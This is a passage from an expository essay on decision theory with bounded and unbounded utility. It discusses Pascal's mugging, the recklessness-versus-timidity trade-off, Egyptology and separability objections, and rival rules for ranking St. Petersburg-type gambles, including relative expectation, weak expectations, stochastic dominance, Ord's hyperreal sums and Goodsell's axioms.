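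This bound is low enough to stop a mugging, although, as Kosonen points out, the agent would still give the mugger something. With Pascal's credence of 10^−16, it would sacrifice up to a millionth of a life, about 40 minutes out of 80 years, and the mugger can repeat the demand.

### The devil's 50,000 trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After accepting 50,000 exchanges, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working.

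Each exchange looks like a bargain, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the first. A theory that approves of the whole series is called reckless, and one that rejects some exchange of this kind, however much the devil offers, is called timid. More exactly, a theory is timid if, however small a loss of probability must be to count as slight, there is some payoff and some slight loss in the probability of getting it that no larger payoff can make up for.

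The only other possibility is to give up transitivity. To prove this, suppose a theory is transitive and not timid. Then, for some standard of "slight", a large enough increase in the payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. We can start with any guaranteed payoff and any target probability, such as one in a trillion. If a 0.1% reduction counts as slight, about 27,600 reductions reach the target, and at each step some larger payoff makes the new prospect better than the previous one. By transitivity, a one-in-a-trillion chance of the final payoff is better than the original guaranteed payoff. The starting payoff and the target were arbitrary, so the theory is reckless.

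If what counts as a slight reduction in probability varies with the starting probability, a series of ever smaller reductions could never reach the target. Beckstead and Thomas rule this out by requiring that, for each probability, every number in some interval around it counts as close. Finitely many of these intervals cover the range from the target up to 1, so finitely many slight reductions are always enough.

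If x counts years of life instead of lives, the agent with the bounded function accepts 13 exchanges and then stops. It then has a 98.7% chance of living ten trillion years, so stopping there seems sensible. But it would refuse the next exchange even if the devil offered 10^50,000 years in that single exchange.

To answer the defense that this refusal is reasonable because even a 0.1% loss matters when so much is at stake, Beckstead and Thomas describe a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. The first upgrade gives it a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The next upgrade raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. Each upgrade seems clearly worthwhile, because it multiplies the likelier payoff by ten and at worst saves one life fewer. After 1,000 upgrades, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. But the agent refuses the twentieth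 upgrade. By then the machine usually saves 10^22 lives when it works, and the agent cares more about a 0.1% chance of losing one life than about a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many.

### Headaches and lollipops

In one of Kosonen's cases, the agent chooses between two prospects that depend on a fair coin:

- A creates 10^30 good lives if the coin lands heads, and gives one person a headache if it lands tails.
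- B creates 10^60 good lives if the coin lands heads, and gives two people headaches if it lands tails.

Suppose, for illustration, that a headache is as bad as losing a millionth of a good life, so its utility is about −10^−16. The extra lives in B add at most 10^−20, because the utility of 10^30 lives is already within 10^−20 of the limit. The agent therefore prefers A, and counts the second headache as ten thousand times more important than all the extra lives.

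A lower bound has a similar effect. Let u(−x) = −u(x), so that miserable lives count against the total and their badness also levels off. If a lollipop is worth a hundred-millionth of a good life, the agent prefers a coin toss between 10^60 miserable lives and two lollipops to a coin toss between 10^30 miserable lives and one lollipop. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of result especially hard to accept, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad. Utility could be bounded only above, but a St. Petersburg game with losses would then have an expected utility of minus infinity.

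However, these numbers are far larger than any the agent is likely to face. When at most a million lives are at stake and the total includes no others, its utility function differs from a straight line by at most about 0.01%, and one headache never outweighs a life.

### Lives the agent cannot affect

That defence depends on which lives count towards x. Suppose the agent can create one life for certain or take a 1 in 50 billion chance of creating a vast number. If it counts only lives from now on, it takes the certain life, because it gambles only when the chance is better than one in ten billion. If it also counts the roughly 100 billion people who have already lived, that threshold falls to about one in 110 billion, so it gambles. A better estimate of the population of ancient Egypt could therefore affect what it should do today. Jefferson McMahan and Derek Parfit raised this "Egyptology"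 objection against the view that a population's average welfare is what matters, and it applies to this bounded function too.

A bound on utility can lead an agent to bet on long shots as well as to avoid them. Kosonen gives a case, adapted from Beckstead and Thomas, in which the agent doesn't know how good the past was. Suppose there is a 99.9% chance that the past was great, with ten quadrillion good lives, and a 0.1% chance that it was mediocre, with only ten billion. One policy creates ten billion more good lives if the past was great. The other creates a thousand if the past was mediocre. Each does nothing otherwise. The first policy has an expected gain in utility of about 10^−12 and the second of about 2.5 × 10^−11. The agent therefore chooses the second, which offers far fewer lives at much worse odds, because lives count for more in a world that has had fewer of them.

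The same problem arises with distant places. The following case is adapted from one by Beckstead and Thomas, with numbers chosen to fit our function. The agent can choose only one of the two projects and cannot affect the other galaxy.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1 in 20 trillion | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | 10^25 | 0 | 0 |
| Large project creates | 10^37 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project creates | 0 | 10^25 | 0 |

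The large project is far more likely to succeed and would create a trillion times as many lives. But it succeeds only when the other galaxy is already full, so it adds about 5 × 10^−16 to expected utility, while the small project adds about 5 × 10^−14. If the agent were certain that the other galaxy was empty, it would choose the large project.

A different bounded function avoids the dependence on a known background. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) considers the utility −2^(−n) for n happy lives, which rises from −1 towards 0. Adding ten lives to every outcome multiplies every expected utility by 2^−10 and leaves the ranking unchanged, so Egyptology no longer matters. But the formula gives n unhappy lives a utility of −2^n, which has no lower limit. However small the probability, the agent then prefers any given disaster for certain to that probability of a sufficiently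 worse one. Russell proves a general result of this kind, given further assumptions about risk and about how gains in one place can compensate for losses in another.

### Better for no one and worse for someone

Utilitarians often support their view with the ex ante Pareto principle. Under this principle, one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Kosonen proves that an agent violates this principle if it ranks outcomes by total welfare and prospects by the expected value of a bounded function of that total.

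Suppose, for example, that welfare comes in units of one good life, and a fair coin determines how well everyone fares:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else, in total | 10^12 | 0 |
| Alice, if the agent plays safe | 1 | 1 |
| Alice, if the agent gambles | 3 | 0.5 |

The gamble gives Alice an average of 1.75 units instead of 1 and affects nobody else. If that makes it better for her, the gamble is better according to ex ante Pareto. But the agent plays safe. After heads, Alice's two extra units add only about 2 × 10^−14 to utility, because the world already contains a trillion good lives. After tails, the half unit she loses lowers utility by 5 × 10^−11, about 2,500 times as much.

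The example assumes that the higher average is better for Alice, which she might deny if she dislikes risk. Kosonen's proof works whatever her attitude to risk:

1. Choose a gamble that the agent would rank above playing safe if Alice were the only person. If playing safe were at least as good for her, this ranking would already conflict with ex ante Pareto. So the gamble must be better for Alice.
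2. Now add other people whose lives are excellent if she wins and neutral if she loses. Her possible loss costs as much utility as before, but her possible gain adds less and less as the number of people grows. With enough people, the agent plays safe.
3. The gamble is still better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, so the agent breaks the principle.

The proof adapts a 1955 result by John Harsanyi, who showed that if individual and overall rankings all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and ex ante Pareto holds, overall utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights, this sum is unbounded unless the number of people is bounded.

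A defender of the bound can say that the agent is protecting welfare where there is least of it. That motive is reasonable, but here it leaves Alice worse off and benefits nobody. The result is a serious problem for utilitarians in particular, though it doesn't favour every alternative to a bound, since Kosonen notes that ignoring small probabilities also leads to violations of ex ante Pareto.

### Arguments for recklessness

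Several of these drawbacks come from violating separability, the principle that a choice between two options should not depend on anything distant that is the same in both. One argument for recklessness combines this principle with stochastic dominance. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach at least one. Almost all decision theorists accept that the dominant prospect is better.

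Suppose the choice is between one life for certain and a 10% chance of 11 lives. A distant planet will have no lives if the gamble would win. Otherwise it will have between 1 and 10, with a 9% chance of each number. The totals for both places are:

| Total lives | Probability with the certain life | Probability with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 2 to 10 | 9% each | 9% each |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

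The gamble moves 1% of the probability from the worst total to the best, so it stochastically dominates the alternative. By separability, it must also be better when we leave out the distant planet. The same construction works for a one-in-a-trillion chance if the prize is a little over a trillion lives, which makes the theory reckless.

Russell replies that separability can't be true in general if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Suppose a St. Petersburg game W creates 2^n lives, and two slightly worse games, X and Y, each create 2^n − 1 lives with the same probabilities. By separability, W here and W in another galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But W's coin flips and one additional coin can determine the outcomes of both X and Y. If the additional coin lands heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, the numbers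 are swapped. X and Y then have the right probabilities, but together they always create as many lives as two copies of W. So the two pairs must be equally good, which contradicts what separability implies.

The argument for recklessness works if we restrict separability to gambles with finitely many outcomes. But Russell asks what could justify only the restricted principle, since the idea that distant events are irrelevant seems to apply to all gambles. Someone who has learned that the general principle is false should therefore be less confident in the restricted one.

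Russell sets out another argument, from Hayden Wilkinson. Suppose an agent rejects recklessness and therefore prefers some certain good to a long shot. The agent is also unsure how well people fared in the ancient Indus Valley, and gives some credence to very good and very bad possibilities. With the right spread of credences, the long shot plus this uncertain past stochastically dominates the certain good plus the same past, so the agent should take the long shot. But the agent knows that if it learned exactly what happened in the Indus Valley, it would no longer prefer the long shot, whatever it learned. Wilkinson finds this inconsistency more absurd than recklessness.

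The argument relies on the principle that if, whatever one learned, one option would not be better than another, then it is not better now. But reckless agents violate this principle themselves. The player, for example, thinks ticket A is better than ticket B minus $100, but would no longer think so after learning what A paid, whatever the amount. Russell therefore shows that Wilkinson's premises contradict each other. Combined with other standard axioms, the principle supports bounded utility.

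Russell also describes a bounded theory that keeps separability by giving each part of the world its own bounded function and adding the results. If x lives are nearby and y are far away, for example, utility might be u(x) + u(y). The number of lives in another galaxy then does not affect choices about this one. But a trillion lives in one galaxy have a utility of 0.99, while the same trillion divided equally between two galaxies have 1.96. It is hard to believe that moving half the population could nearly double the value of the world. Russell finds every consistent option strange and does not choose between them, but argues that recklessness can no longer be defended as the more elegant view.

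Reckless agents also have trouble knowing when to stop. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are almost certain that nobody can achieve an infinitely good outcome, and must divide their resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to achieve such an outcome. If they are reckless and consider an infinite payoff better than any finite one, they will probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure makes them more certain that the search is hopeless, but they continue unless their credence in success reaches exactly 0.

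### A limit on goodness or on utility

An agent could hold that the trillionth good life adds as much goodness as the first and still use a bounded function of total goodness as its utility function, because utilities here represent preferences between gambles. A contributor to *utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* suggests this approach to utilitarians, with the arctangent of total welfare as an example. The arctangent never exceeds π/2, so it can handle any gamble over finite populations, but it gives no guidance about infinite ones.

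The two kinds of limit need different defences. If goodness itself levels off, the agent can refuse the devil's next trade simply because the extra years would hardly be better. It is believable that goodness levels off as one life gets longer, and the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would become tedious. It is much less believable that goodness levels off as the number of lives grows, since a new person's happiness isn't worth less to that person because others are happy.

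If the utility used in decisions levels off but the value of outcomes does not, every life keeps its full value, but the agent must explain why an outcome that really is a trillion times better can't justify a 0.1% increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as an implausibly extreme aversion to risk. If utility also has a lower bound, the agent has to be extremely risk-seeking about very bad outcomes.

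Lara Buchak's theory of risk offers a more moderate form of caution, but it doesn't prevent recklessness. It replaces the probability p of a prize with a weight r(p), which may be much smaller than p. As long as r(p) is above 0 and u is unbounded, a large enough prize y still makes r(p) × u(y) exceed any given level.

Some philosophers doubt that goodness and the utilities that guide choice are separate quantities. John Broome has suggested that a claim about *how much* better one outcome is than another may get its meaning only from how the two weigh against each other in gambles. In that case, a bound on these utilities would also be a bound on goodness.

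### Reasons for a bound

The axiomatic arguments give an agent a reason to have a bounded utility function if its preferences cover a wide enough range of infinite gambles. But they give no reason to choose a low bound over one so high that the agent would still hand its wallet to Pascal's mugger.

Introspection might help locate the bound. Some people report that when they imagine better and better worlds, the improvements seem to level off, as if they were approaching an ideal. Someone whose only goal was to have more paper clips would have no such feeling, since another paper clip would always be just as welcome. Such a feeling is some evidence about a person's own preferences, but weaker evidence about morality, because failing to picture the difference between 10^30 and 10^60 happy lives would feel much the same as not caring about it.

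An agent close to its bound is no less willing to act, though a common worry is that it would become jaded and stop caring about anything new. With a trillion lives in the world, our agent gives one more life about a ten-thousandth of the utility it would give that life in an empty world. But if all its options are small changes to the same world, their utilities shrink by nearly the same factor, so its choices stay almost the same. The bound makes a difference when the agent compares large changes or doesn't know how many lives the world contains.

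Aumann's intuition that nobody should stake a long and happy life on a tiny chance of something better supports a much lower bound than the one in our example. If x counts years and K is ten billion, 80 years have a utility of 8 × 10^−9, so the agent would stake them on a 1 in 100 million chance of a long enough life. If K is 20 years, 80 years have a utility of 0.8, and the agent refuses any gamble with less than an 80% chance of survival. The intuition is a good reason for a low bound on the value of one's own lifespan, but it is little help in deciding how many other people's lives should count.

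*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* answers Aumann with infinite utilities. Its example is a patient who has weeks to live and can have an operation that will bring either a long, happy life or immediate death. If the long life is infinitely better than a few weeks, the patient should have the operation however small its chance of success. The paper argues that this preference is not irrational. But many people would be as unwilling to risk their last few weeks on a tiny chance as they would be to risk a good life.

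Physical limits might also justify a bound. A finite universe can support only so many lives, so even a utility function that gives every life equal weight may be bounded in practice. But Kosonen points out that the universe may be infinite, and that any limit on a finite one could still be far too high to stop a mugging. If the limit were 10^80 lives, for instance, the agent would give up one life for a 10^−79 chance of reaching it.

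Cromwell's rule requires some credence that there is no physical limit, and even a small credence can make the expected utility diverge again, as with limits on a benefactor's prizes. A bound in the utility function itself doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about physics.

### Choosing a utility function and its bound

Yudkowsky has objected to proposals to bound utility on the grounds that a utility function "is not up for grabs". It describes what an agent cares about, and a mathematical difficulty is not a reason to care about something else. If someone thinks saving a million lives is exactly a million times as important as saving one, and saving a billion is a thousand times as important again, telling them to use a bounded function amounts to telling them to care less about the additional lives.

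This is a good objection to choosing a bound merely to make the sums converge. It has less force if the utility function only represents preferences between gambles. Someone may be sure that all lives matter equally and yet, on reflection, refuse to give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a 10^−20 chance of saving any number of lives. A bounded function then describes their preferences accurately, and the objection counts against revising it. It is harder to argue for a bound to someone whose considered preferences really are reckless, such as Methuselah, who would exchange a dollar for any chance, however small, of enough extra years. Anyone arguing for a bound has to persuade Methuselah that these preferences are mistaken, and the money pumps are better suited to that than the fact that the sums diverge.

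Someone who accepts a bound must still decide how quickly utility approaches it. The highest value of u is only a matter of units, but K affects choices. The table shows the effects of K in a world with no other lives.

| K | Smallest chance worth giving up one certain life for | Certain lives that beat a 99% chance of any number |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 1 in 10,000 | 990,000 |
| 10 billion | About 1 in 10 billion | 990 billion |
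| 10^20 | About 1 in 10^20 | 9.9 × 10^21 |

A low K protects the agent from muggers but makes it timid about ordinary disasters. With K at 10,000, it would rather save 990,000 people for certain than have a 99% chance of saving everyone on Earth. A high K avoids this but leaves the agent vulnerable to muggers. Other bounded functions give different figures, but none with diminishing returns can avoid the trade-off. If the smallest acceptable chance is p, the number in the last column must be at least 0.99/p.

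For an individual, this arbitrariness is no worse than that of any other taste. One can find K by asking which gambles the person would accept, just as one can find a traveller's utility for Bangkok with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The arbitrariness is more troubling in a moral theory, because nothing about good lives seems to make ten billion a better constant than twenty billion. The thresholds for ignoring small probabilities are arbitrary in the same way.

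An agent might therefore be uncertain which K is right. Suppose it gives equal credence to ten billion and 10^20, and averages the two utility functions. If it scales both to a maximum of 1, it will give up a guaranteed life only for a chance better than about 1 in 20 billion. If it scales them so that the first life has the same utility on both, a chance of about 1 in 50 quintillion is enough. The choice of scale affects the required chance far more than the agent's credences do.

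Giving some credence to unbounded theories is riskier still. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent that treats uncertainty about values like any other uncertainty, and never ranks one option above another if every theory it takes seriously ranks them the other way. By Harsanyi's theorem, its utility function must be a weighted sum of those theories' utility functions. If one of these has no upper limit, neither does the sum, except in special cases where theories cancel out, and the agent is reckless however little weight it gives that theory. The agent can avoid this by following only the theory it finds most credible, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have proposed. Otherwise, it must assign probability 1 to the claim that value is bounded, which Cromwell's rule allows only for logical truths.

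## Ranking gambles with infinite expected value

An agent that gives any weight to unbounded theories needs a way to compare gambles whose expected utility is infinite or undefined. Several philosophers leave the agent's credences and utilities as they are and change the rule for comparing gambles. Four games show how their rules differ:

- S is the St. Petersburg game, which pays 2^n units if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n.
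- S + 1 is the Petrograd game, which uses the same tosses and pays one unit more in every case.
- Half a chance of S pays the prize from S if an extra coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise.
- S′ is an independent copy of S, played with a different coin.

All four gambles have infinite expected utility. Yet S + 1 seems one unit better than S, S seems better than a 50% chance of S, and S and S′ seem equally good.

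### Averaging the differences

In 2008 the philosopher Mark Colyvan proposed subtracting the payoffs before averaging them. The relative expectation of A over B is

Σ p(s) × (A(s) − B(s)),

where s runs over the possible states. A is better than B if this sum is positive.

S + 1 pays one unit more than S in every state, so its relative expectation over S is 1. The rule also favours the altered Petrograd game over S. The game pays less than S in one very unlikely case, but that case lowers the relative expectation by only 2/2^100. A gamble that pays out S only if an extra coin lands heads loses the whole prize on tails. The relative expectation of S over this gamble is +∞, so S is better.

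The rule doesn't rank S against S′, because each pays more than the other in infinitely many states, and the weighted gains and losses both add up to infinity. For the same reason, it doesn't rank S against a 50% chance of S′, although a 50% chance of S′ has the same odds and prizes as a 50% chance of S.

Sharing tosses doesn't always help. Let X and W be St. Petersburg games played with the same coin, where X starts with the first toss and W with the second. X pays 2 if the first toss is heads, and otherwise twice what W pays. If W pays 2^m, X is equally likely to pay 2 or 2^(m+1), so on average it pays one unit more than W. Adding the probability-weighted differences one value of m at a time gives 1 in favour of X. But pairing the gain for each m with the loss for the next m gives 1/2, so the total depends on the order, as in the Pasadena game.

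The construction that Russell used against separability shows that we cannot call X and W equally good and treat the difference between them as worth nothing, even though they have the same odds and prizes. Let Y be the same as X, but with heads and tails swapped on the first toss. X and Y together always pay exactly 2 units more than two copies of W, so if X − W and Y − W were each worth nothing, two worthless differences would add up to a guaranteed gain of 2.

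Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane published an argument of this kind in 2009, concluding that gambles with the same odds and prizes need not be equally good. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, rejects that conclusion and gives up the general rule about differences instead. That seems the better choice, because it is hard to see why the toss a game starts from should matter.

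### Long-run averages

Kenny Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* (2008) considers the average payoff of a game played many times. A game has a strong expectation of v if, with probability 1, the average payoff converges to v as play continues. It has a weak expectation of v if, for any margin of error, the probability that the average of n plays lies within that margin of v approaches 1 as n grows. A game can have a weak expectation even if the average keeps straying from v occasionally, as long as this becomes increasingly unlikely at any given stage.

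The Pasadena game has no strong expectation but has a weak one of ln 2. Goodsell (2025), in *Symmetries of Value*, states one condition for a weak expectation, which is that the probability of a payoff larger than t, in either direction, must shrink faster than 1/t. In the Pasadena game, a payoff of size 2^n/n or more has a probability of about 2/2^n. The product of the two is about 2/n, which goes to 0 as n grows. In the St. Petersburg game, a prize of at least 2^n has a probability of exactly 2/2^n, so the product is 2 however large n is. The average payoff in that game rises slowly without settling, to around 10 units after a thousand plays and 20 after a million.

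Weak expectations therefore give no finite value to any of the four test games, but we can still compare two games by their average *difference* per play. The difference between S + 1 and S is always 1. The difference between S and a 50% chance of S′ grows without limit and is around 10 units after a million plays, so this method ranks a pair that relative expectation doesn't. The difference between S and S′ never settles on a fixed value. After a million plays, one of them is still likely to be ahead by a unit or more per play, and S and S′ are equally likely to be the one ahead.

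Easwaran's critics doubt that long-run averages should guide a single choice. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. Sprenger and Heesen deny in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations* that weak expectations have normative force in the standard framework, and they prefer to work with bounded utility.

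The method doesn't work for some distributions. The average of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is as widely spread as a single draw. Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence may support a distribution of this kind for the total value of humanity's future. If so, the problem affects ordinary moral choices as well as hypothetical gambles.

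### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

Stochastic dominance ranks all three test pairs. S + 1 is at least as likely as S to reach every level of utility and more likely to reach some. The same is true of S compared with a 50% chance of S. S and S′ have identical odds, so they are equally good. These rankings don't depend on which coins the games use.

Stochastic dominance is a very weak decision rule on its own, though. It doesn't even rank S above a certain 3 units, because S pays only 2 units half the time. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that stochastic dominance can rank many more gambles once the agent accounts for its uncertainty about everything its choice doesn't affect. A gamble that doesn't dominate its alternative in isolation may dominate it when both include the same uncertain background.

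Suppose the choice is between 1 unit for certain and a half chance of 3 units. Let the background B be a whole number, positive or negative. Zero is the most probable value, and each step away from zero is 0.9 times as probable as the one before. To see which option is more likely to bring the total to at least k + 1, we need to consider only three values of B:

- If B is k, the certain unit is enough, but losing the gamble leaves the total too low.
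- If B is k − 1 or k − 2, the certain unit is not enough, but winning the gamble is.

Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble dominates if no value k is more probable than k − 1 and k − 2 combined. This condition holds because k − 1 and k − 2 are together at least 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 times as probable as k. If the probability halved with each step instead, that figure could be as low as 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and the gamble would not dominate.

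With this background, a chance q of y units dominates 1 unit for certain exactly when q × (1 − 0.9^y) ≥ 0.1. A chance of 10% or less is therefore never dominant, however large the prize. A wider background, in which each step is 0.999999 times as probable as the last, lowers the threshold to one in a million. Tarsney sees this as an advantage, because the approach agrees with expected utility in many ordinary cases without requiring anyone to bet on sufficiently tiny probabilities.

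The approach therefore ranks the St. Petersburg game, S, above only modest guaranteed payoffs. S dominates a guaranteed 4 units but not 5 with the narrower background, and about 20 with the wider one. An agent who follows only this rule may either give up a larger guaranteed payoff for S or refuse to.

### Ord's hyperreal sums

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Toby Ord replaces the single value +∞ with hyperreal numbers so that an agent can calculate with the values of infinite gambles. Other philosophers had used hyperreals for infinitesimal credences. An infinite sum is ordinarily the limit of its partial sums, if there is one. Ord instead uses the whole sequence of partial sums to represent a hyperreal number. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and this sequence represents ω. The partial sums of 2 + 2 + 2 + … represent 2ω, and those of 1 + 2 + 3 + … represent ω(ω + 1)/2.

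To find a gamble's expected value, Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, multiplying each by its probability. In the St. Petersburg game, only powers of 2 have a positive probability, and each contributes 1.

| Utility level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum so far | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

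The sum up to level N is the number of powers of 2 from 2 to N, which is ⌊log₂ N⌋ (log₂ N rounded down). The expected value of the game is therefore ⌊log₂ ω⌋. A chance p of playing multiplies the probability of every prize by p, and therefore every partial sum, so its expected value is p × ⌊log₂ ω⌋. A one-half chance of playing is worth exactly half as much as the game, and an independent copy of the game is worth the same as the original.

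The value ⌊log₂ ω⌋ is a small infinity. If Heaven is worth ω, a one-in-a-million chance of Heaven is worth ω/1,000,000, which is far more. Ord considers it a virtue of the theory that infinite gambles can differ in value as much as finite ones do.

Ord argues that this undermines a common argument for bounded utility. Many theorists adopt a bound because infinite expectations cannot be compared, but a bound also changes how an agent ranks finite options. Ord calls adopting a bound for this reason premature, since "there are technical solutions to the technical problems".

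The solution has limits, most of which Ord lists. Some comparisons depend on the ultrafilter, the choice of which infinite sets of positions count as large. Ord accepts a comparison only if it holds on every ultrafilter. The first test pair, S and S + 1, fails this standard. The prizes of S + 1 are 3, 5, 9, 17 and so on. At level 9, S + 1 has a sum of 3.875 and S has a sum of 3. At level 8, the sum for S + 1 is only 2.75, because the prize of 9 is just above the cutoff, while the sum for S is already 3. S + 1 also has the lower sum at every other power of 2. On an ultrafilter that counts the powers of 2 as a large set, S + 1 is therefore worth slightly less than S, although it always pays more.

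This trouble comes from summing over utility levels, since adding to the prizes moves them relative to the cutoff. Ord suggests arranging the states from worst to best and summing over their probabilities instead, up to 1 − 1/ω. S + 1 is then better than S by 1 − 1/ω on every ultrafilter. Ord hopes that a theory of this kind would also make a gamble twice as good when every prize doubles, while keeping the rule that a chance p is worth p times as much. For the St. Petersburg game, it can't do both. After the first toss, the game gives an even chance of 2 units or a St. Petersburg game with doubled prizes. If S is worth v, and the doubled game is worth 2v, then

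v = (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × 2v) = 1 + v,

which no hyperreal number satisfies. With the new method of summing, doubling works, but half a chance of S is worth half a unit less than half of v.

The order of summation matters even more if one adds the contributions toss by toss. The St. Petersburg game is then worth 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ω, as much as Heaven. Ord also has no principled reason to stop the original sum at ω. Stopping at 2ω would make the game worth one unit more. Ord suggests that this may be no worse than choosing one platinum rod to define the metre.

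Continuity fails in its usual form because any non-infinitesimal chance of Heaven, however small, is better than the St. Petersburg game. Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitesimal probabilities in the mixtures. For example, a 1/ω chance of Heaven is worth 1 unit, which is less than the game. Dropping the axiom may have practical drawbacks, since Kosonen notes money-pump arguments for continuity as well as for the other axioms.

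Ord also grants that comparisons alone don't require hyperreals. For endless streams of utility, for example, his policy of requiring agreement on every ultrafilter gives the same ranking as an older rule, by which one stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. But he says numbers are still useful for further calculation. Mathematicians could also replace π with statements about the areas of polygons, but their work would be much more cumbersome.

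### Goodsell's axioms

Goodsell asks which principles of choice can be jointly consistent with unbounded utility. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), which began as a chapter of the dissertation, keeps completeness, transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance, along with ordinary expected utility for gambles with finitely many outcomes. It gives up countable dominance and continuity.

Goodsell proves that the surviving axioms are consistent. The main step is to limit every payoff to between −t and t units, which makes all expected utilities finite. One gamble is better than another if its expected utility under these limits is higher for all sufficiently large t.

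| Cap | S or S′ | S + 1 | Half a chance of S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 | 11.998 | 5.5 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 12.999 | 6 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | almost 22 | 10.5 |

This method ranks all three pairs as intuition suggests. In some other pairs, the gambles keep overtaking each other as the cap rises, so the ranking is incomplete. An ultrafilter can settle those cases, but it introduces the arbitrariness that Ord's theory has.

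Surprisingly, this model ranks a gamble that pays n units with probability 1/2^n below 2 units for certain, even though the gamble's expected utility is 2. Every cap cuts off some of the gamble's prizes, so its capped value is always below 2. Other models of the same axioms rank the two equally, so the axioms don't settle the question. Goodsell concludes that expected utility theory for infinitely many outcomes is an extra assumption, and a doubtful one for anyone who has rejected countable dominance. Few other writers on unbounded utility question this assumption.

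*Symmetries of Value* strengthens the axioms. If one gamble is better than another, it should remain better when every outcome of both improves by the same amount, or when every outcome of both doubles. If gains and losses are swapped, the ranking should reverse. Goodsell proves that these principles are consistent with the earlier axioms but do not follow from them. Together they determine values for some games that have no expected utility. One such game, P, pays (−2)^n with probability 1/2^n, so its prizes are −2, 4, −8 and so on.

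1. After the first toss, P is an even chance of −2 or of a copy of P with every prize multiplied by −2.
2. If P were better than −1/2, the multiplied copy would be worse than 1, because multiplying by −2 reverses the ranking.
3. P would then be worse than an even chance of −2 or 1, which is worth −1/2. This contradicts the assumption.
4. The same reasoning rules out P being worse than −1/2, so by completeness it is worth exactly −1/2.

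With a mild continuity assumption about gambles that differ by ever smaller expected amounts, the axioms also imply that the Pasadena game is worth ln 2, its weak expectation. They also imply a version of Colyvan's rule that depends only on odds and prizes, so S + 1 is one unit better than both S and its independent copy S′. This gives relative expectation a deeper justification than its success with particular examples.

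### What better rankings leave unsolved

The table adds a comparison between S and 3 units for certain, which separates stochastic dominance from the other rules.

| Rule | S + 1 or S | S or half a chance of S | S or S′ | S or 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative expectation | S + 1 | S | Unranked | S |
| Long-run average difference | S + 1 | S | Unranked | S |
| Stochastic dominance | S + 1 | S | Equal | Depends on the background |
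| Ord's sum over utility levels | Depends on the ultrafilter | S | Equal | S |
| Goodsell's capped values | S + 1 | S | Equal | S |

These rules break the ties between infinite expectations, so Ord is right that an argument for bounded utility that rests only on those ties no longer works. But Christiano's proof that a gamble would be better than itself never assigns a number to any gamble, so a richer number system doesn't avoid the contradiction. Any antisymmetric ranking with unbounded utility, including Ord's and Goodsell's, must violate countable dominance.

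For example, an agent who learns what W pays should consider X one unit better, whatever the amount, but Goodsell's agent regards the two games as equally good beforehand. The agent would also still pay to avoid learning the result of a St. Petersburg ticket, for the reason Russell and Isaacs gave. Goodsell accepts such results as surprising facts about infinite gambles.

The proof doesn't apply to stochastic dominance on its own, but only because stochastic dominance doesn't imply the proof's premise that utility is unbounded. For any fixed background, the probability of reaching a given total is a function of the agent's own payoff that always lies between 0 and 1. One option dominates another only if it has at least as high an average on every such function. Tarsney's rule therefore ranks two options only when a whole family of bounded utility functions ranks them the same way, so it satisfies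 countable dominance and never requires a bet on a tiny enough chance. It doesn't forbid such bets either, so a reckless agent can follow it too.

The other rules agree with ordinary expected utility when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, so an agent who follows them is still reckless and gives Pascal's mugger the wallet. Ord accepts that hyperreal values are fanatical in this sense. His best guess is that the answer is a limit on how much morality can demand, so taking the long shot would be better but declining it would be permissible. An agent who declines for that reason still ranks the mugger's offer above keeping the wallet.
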